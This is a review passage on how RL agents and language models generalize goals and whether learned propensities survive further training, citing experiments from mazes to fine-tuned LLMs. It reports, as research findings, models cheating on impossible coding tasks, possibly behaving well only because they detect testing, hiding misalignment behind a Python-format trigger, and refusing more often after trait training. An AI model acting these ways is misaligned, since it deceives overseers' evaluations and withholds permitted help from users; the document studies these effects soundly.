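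In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) likewise found that planning at the time of choice helped agents outside their training tasks, especially when they attended only to the relevant parts of the situation. But most planners that generate intermediate targets treated those targets as reachable even when they were not. Adding a component that rejects impossible targets substantially improved their performance.

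Planning therefore helps an agent cope with new routes and layouts if its model is still accurate there, but it does not determine the agent's goal. Sobal and colleagues gave their planner the goal directly. A planner that had to learn what is valuable from CoinRun's rewards would face the same choice as a habitual agent between the coin and the end of the level.

### Training on the worst levels

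Training on levels where the possible goals conflict can settle that choice, but developers may not know which levels those are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting a second program look for them. It selects the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the difference between the best achievable return and what the agent gets:

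$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $V$ is its expected return, and $\pi'$ ranges over all possible policies. The agent trains on the selected levels, and the program then looks for new ones. The method is called minimax regret because its aim is to make the largest regret as small as possible.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 995 of 1,000 levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.995, if delays don't matter and it never meets the cheese on the way. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop while the mouse still behaves this way. But the mouse's regret is 1 in each of the other five levels, so a program that selects levels with high regret will choose those.

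Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal when that goal conflicts with the intended one in few enough levels. They also proved that an agent within a small margin of the minimax optimum is within the same margin of the best possible return on any mixture of the levels, even if the goals conflict in every level.

The guarantee assumes that the selecting program finds the worst levels. The researchers tested how close practical methods come to this in three grid worlds: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed conflicts in about 10% of levels in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world.

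The regret-based methods generally needed fewer levels with a conflict. In the corner world, all of them worked when 1% of levels contained one. The strongest method kept a collection of high-regret levels, edited them to make similar ones, and used the exact best return for each level. It was robust in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 contained a conflict.

Outside such small worlds, nobody usually knows the best possible return, so the practical versions estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. This estimate failed in the world with keys and chests, where the level-editing method that used it did worse than ordinary training. Suppose an agent could open three chests but wastes its time on keys and has never opened more than one. Because its best result so far is one chest, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is two chests'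 worth of reward. The estimate therefore gives the program no basis for selecting the level.

The methods also fail if conflicts never appear and the program cannot create them. When edits could move the cheese out of the corner, training succeeded even though none of the original levels contained a conflict. This still required a simulator in which the cheese can move and a reward that correctly favours the cheese when it does.

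## Whether learned propensities survive further training

Training on levels where possible goals conflict can correct an agent's goal, but training often continues afterwards. Developers train language models in several stages, and their customers may train the finished model again. A propensity that looks stable before this further training may not survive it.

The word "stable" has two meanings here. A propensity is consistent if the agent shows it across many situations while its weights stay fixed. It is persistent if it remains after training on something else has changed the weights. The lamp-and-tone agent's preference for action A is consistent but not persistent. The agent leans towards A whenever the red lamp is on, with or without the tone, but if it chose B once under the lamp alone and earned a reward, it would lean towards B there from then on.

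### Mazes with one goal after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents with small networks to find an object in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Some agents trained on one goal object for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second object for another 3 million. In some runs the maze also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

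The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first in 100 attempts. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal.

Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects. It could have chosen erratically, or preferred a ring to a plus, a plus to a diamond and a diamond to a ring. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a single score, using the Elo scale from chess. An object that scores 200 points more than another should win 76% of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of cases. An agent's 276 preferences therefore mostly follow from 24 numbers. (The scores describe which object the agent goes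 to, so they are compatible with both habit and planning.)

Averaging the scores of all red objects, or all crosses, shows how much an agent values a feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too.

### What remains of the first goal

One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern held across the two-goal agents, which valued features of the first goal much more than did agents that had never trained on them.

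A different effect appeared when the goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did, while its preference for red grew stronger. Going to red objects already led it to the new goal, so using the shape as well helped little. Psychologists call this blocking. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

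Blocking makes the order of training matter. When the two goals shared a colour, agents often valued crosses much more if they had trained on the cross first. When the goals had nothing in common, order made little difference.

Without distractors, the old goal object never appeared in the second stage, so training never penalised the agents for going to it. This makes the persistence of the first goal less surprising, because a preference is easier to keep when further training doesn't penalise it.

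### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals. "Latent" means that the method works with a few hidden quantities inferred from behaviour, in this case 10, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. It works as follows:

1. Every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. The softmax function turns objects' values into the probabilities of reaching each of them or neither.
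2. For each training stage, the method raises the value of the goal by gradient ascent, much as the two-action agent's training raised the score of A. It also adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number $\tau$, which makes the value level off at $1/\tau$ instead of rising forever.
3. The goal's colour and shape share the increase according to how readily the network learns each of them. Some of the change also spills over to other features.
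4. The next stage starts from the values that the previous one left behind.

Without distractors and spillover, the result of training to the end of a stage is

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \frac{s_i}{s_{\text{colour}}+s_{\text{shape}}}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_{\text{goal}}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the value of the goal's colour or shape, $s_i$ is how readily the network learns it, and $v_{\text{goal}}$ is the goal's value at the start of the stage.

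Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, so the goal's value always ends at 2, and the network learns all features equally readily. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red. Training on the red cross adds the remaining 1, split equally between red and cross, so red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
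|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table reproduces all three effects. Diamonds keep their value while the agent trains on crosses, earlier learning about red blocks learning about the cross, and training order matters only when the goals share a feature. An agent trained on the red diamond and then the red cross should prefer a black diamond to a black cross, even though it trained on a cross most recently. When it reaches either one, it should choose the diamond 62% of the time.

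In the fitted model, the network learns "cross" about twice as readily as "red", so about two thirds of the increase goes to the shape.

To test the method on unseen kinds of training, Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal and then predicted the preferences of agents with two. They also fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted the preferences of agents trained with them. The table gives the prediction error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

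| Prediction method | Two goals | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of goals | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last goal | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Leaving out the first goal makes the predictions much worse, so an agent's latest training alone is a poor guide to its preferences. Ignoring the order of training makes the predictions only slightly worse, so order matters but explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The method also has major limitations, since each agent came from a single training run and the researchers tested only one architecture, one algorithm and at most two stages.

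### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An early propensity might also persist because the network has become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Nikishin and colleagues in which 100 early steps of excessive training harmed an agent's performance for hundreds of thousands of steps. They called the effect of early experience "primacy bias". It arises partly because the replay buffer fills gradually, so the network trains on the earliest experiences more often than on later ones.

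The causes of plasticity loss are still unclear, as *AltNet* (2025) notes. Networks that lose plasticity often have inactive units and unusually large weights, but these signs do not always occur together. One remedy is to reset part or all of the network periodically. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with noisy observations and actions, and found that the loss was greatest early in training. Noise made it worse in harder tasks but could help preserve plasticity in easier ones. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that plasticity loss also depends on how random the policy is. They studied PPO, the algorithm that trained the maze agents, though on tasks with continuous actions. Most experiments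 change the task abruptly, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that gradual change reduces the loss.

Brown and Young consider their results consistent with these effects. But their agents' rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, so the agents could still learn. The blocking in the mazes seems to result more from how training divides credit between features than from the network having stopped learning.

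Early training can also hinder later learning without leaving any visible propensity. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained image classifiers on random labels and then mainly on correct ones. By the end, networks of every size had mostly stopped predicting the random labels, but small networks were less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. Very large networks were almost unaffected.

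*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tentatively concludes that scale delays the loss of plasticity (the ability to learn from new data), often for a long time, but does not prevent it. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, giving larger models more data. At every size, models that trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before switching to English halfway through were worse at predicting English at the end than models that had started with English. Mixing some of the later English text in from the start reduced the gap.

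Reinforcement learning may also change a pretrained model less than its improved scores suggest. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models rewarded for correct answers to reasoning problems. Training barely changed the models' internal features, and one could often approximate their outputs by treating the effect of the weight changes as linear. On a mixture of problems, the models improved most on those they already handled well. Long training on hard problems taught them to solve some they couldn't solve before, but they also forgot how to solve some easy ones. If propensities behave like these skills, those from pretraining should mostly survive ordinary reinforcement learning, and should be most likely to be lost when training changes the model a lot.

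### Training for beneficial traits

In June 2026, OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning can make good propensities last. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They used a language model to write conversations that test these traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots brightened within 50 minutes for a VIP visit. Responses score higher if they favour a low-risk workaround over updating the whole fleet and clearly state the remaining risk.

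These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute, but only on standard data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, covering deception, cheating on tasks and health advice, among other things. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three showed a significant decline.

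A model whose trait conversations were all about health still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one that tests whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better). A model trained without health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations. But a model trained on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore required the trait reward, not just the conversations.

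Some of the improvement might come from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. The model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and the experiments on reward-seeking make this concern more serious. On 16 evaluations based on real use of OpenAI's products, the trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

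To test consistency under pressure, the researchers told both models to act as a bad medical adviser. Across five health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Telling the models to act as a careful medical adviser improved both scores by about the same amount. Trait training had therefore made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it harder to steer in general.

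To test persistence, they fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

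The harmful training still made the model much worse at medicine, but the damage spread far less to other behaviour than it did in the comparison model, which had received no reinforcement learning at all. The test left out the baseline trained on standard data, which would have been the fair comparison. The results therefore show that something in the earlier training protected the model, but not that the beneficial traits did. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that further work must separate the effect of trait training from that of reinforcement learning in general.

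### When further training changes a propensity

Other experiments suggest that a propensity's survival depends heavily on the subject of the later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) started with a language model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic documents. The model scored 60.2% on 30 English test questions. Supervised fine-tuning on general helpfulness reduced the score to 35.7%, while after fine-tuning on code it was 65.2%, an increase that could be chance. Neither data set was about animals, but everyday requests for help and advice are closer to moral questions than programming is.

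Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 15.4% on a larger multilingual test after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training. The original model's results on the English and non-English questions imply a score of about 44% on that test, so even coding training seems to have weakened the model's compassion this time. This may be an example of the side effects that *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes.

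The training method also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers. They first fine-tuned copies of a model on different mixtures of the two, which produced preferences ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then tried to make each copy neutral:

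- A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture worked for every copy.
- With direct preference optimisation, which makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one, balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. Copies with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers.
- When the later training included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, no mixture could make some of the copies neutral.

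A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if it gives the same answer every time, because the rewards don't differ. This probably explains why some extreme preferences survived. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by supplying the answer the model never gives.

A propensity can also survive because the new data rarely conflict with it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning quickly set a model's stance on topics such as immigration, and that later preference training rarely changed it much. In standard data sets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly express similar values. When the researchers built data in which the two answers expressed clearly different values, preference training did change the model's stance.

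### Propensities that a test misses

Two models with the same preference can react differently when a prompt or further training pushes against it. Liu and colleagues compared models that started out differently but all favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training. The table shows how many of those answers switched to Republican ones when a prompt demanded it, and how many switched after fine-tuning on Republican answers.

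| Preference after the first stage | Switched by a prompt | Switched by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The models that had started out Republican almost never gave way to the prompt, but more training easily returned them to their old answers. Their new preference was consistent under pressure but not persistent. (After only two stages of training, the differences in the last column were much smaller.)

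Further training can also leave a propensity in place but restrict it to certain situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Harmful answers to standard questions became very rare. They were about ten times more common, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. That rate is still low, so the later training had removed most of the problem.

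Mixing the two kinds of data hid far more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions with the coding prompt, but to fewer than 0.4% without it. Researchers who tested the model only without that prompt would have concluded it was safe.

A propensity may leave detectable traces even when it no longer shows in a model's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait, then trained a second model on its outputs after filtering out everything related to the trait. They repeated this for ten generations. The original models expressed the trait in every answer, while the first generation expressed it in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never expressed the trait, but a probe of the activations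 still detected it on every test prompt. Testing whether this trace can still affect behaviour would require an intervention.

### Why the maze results may not carry over

In both the maze and language model experiments, later training mostly changed the propensities it involved. Training with the red cross did not change the value of diamonds, and fine-tuning on code left compassion for animals largely intact. Brown and Young knew in advance that colour and shape were the relevant features in the mazes, but nobody knows the equivalent features for a language model, so it is hard to predict which propensities a new data set will affect. For example, helpfulness training weakened compassion even though the two seem compatible.

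The maze agents also started from random weights, so their first goal was the first thing they learned. A language model begins reinforcement learning with propensities from pretraining, which may agree or conflict with the new reward. Later stages of training may use supervised examples as well as rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that supervised and reward-based training can differ greatly in what they erase.

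Latent policy gradients gives each feature one value that applies in every maze. This suits agents whose preferences fit a single score per object. Dubiński and colleagues' models behave differently depending on the format of the requested answer, so the method would need extra variables for context to describe them. To use it on language models, researchers would have to find out which contexts matter before they could predict which propensities survive further training.
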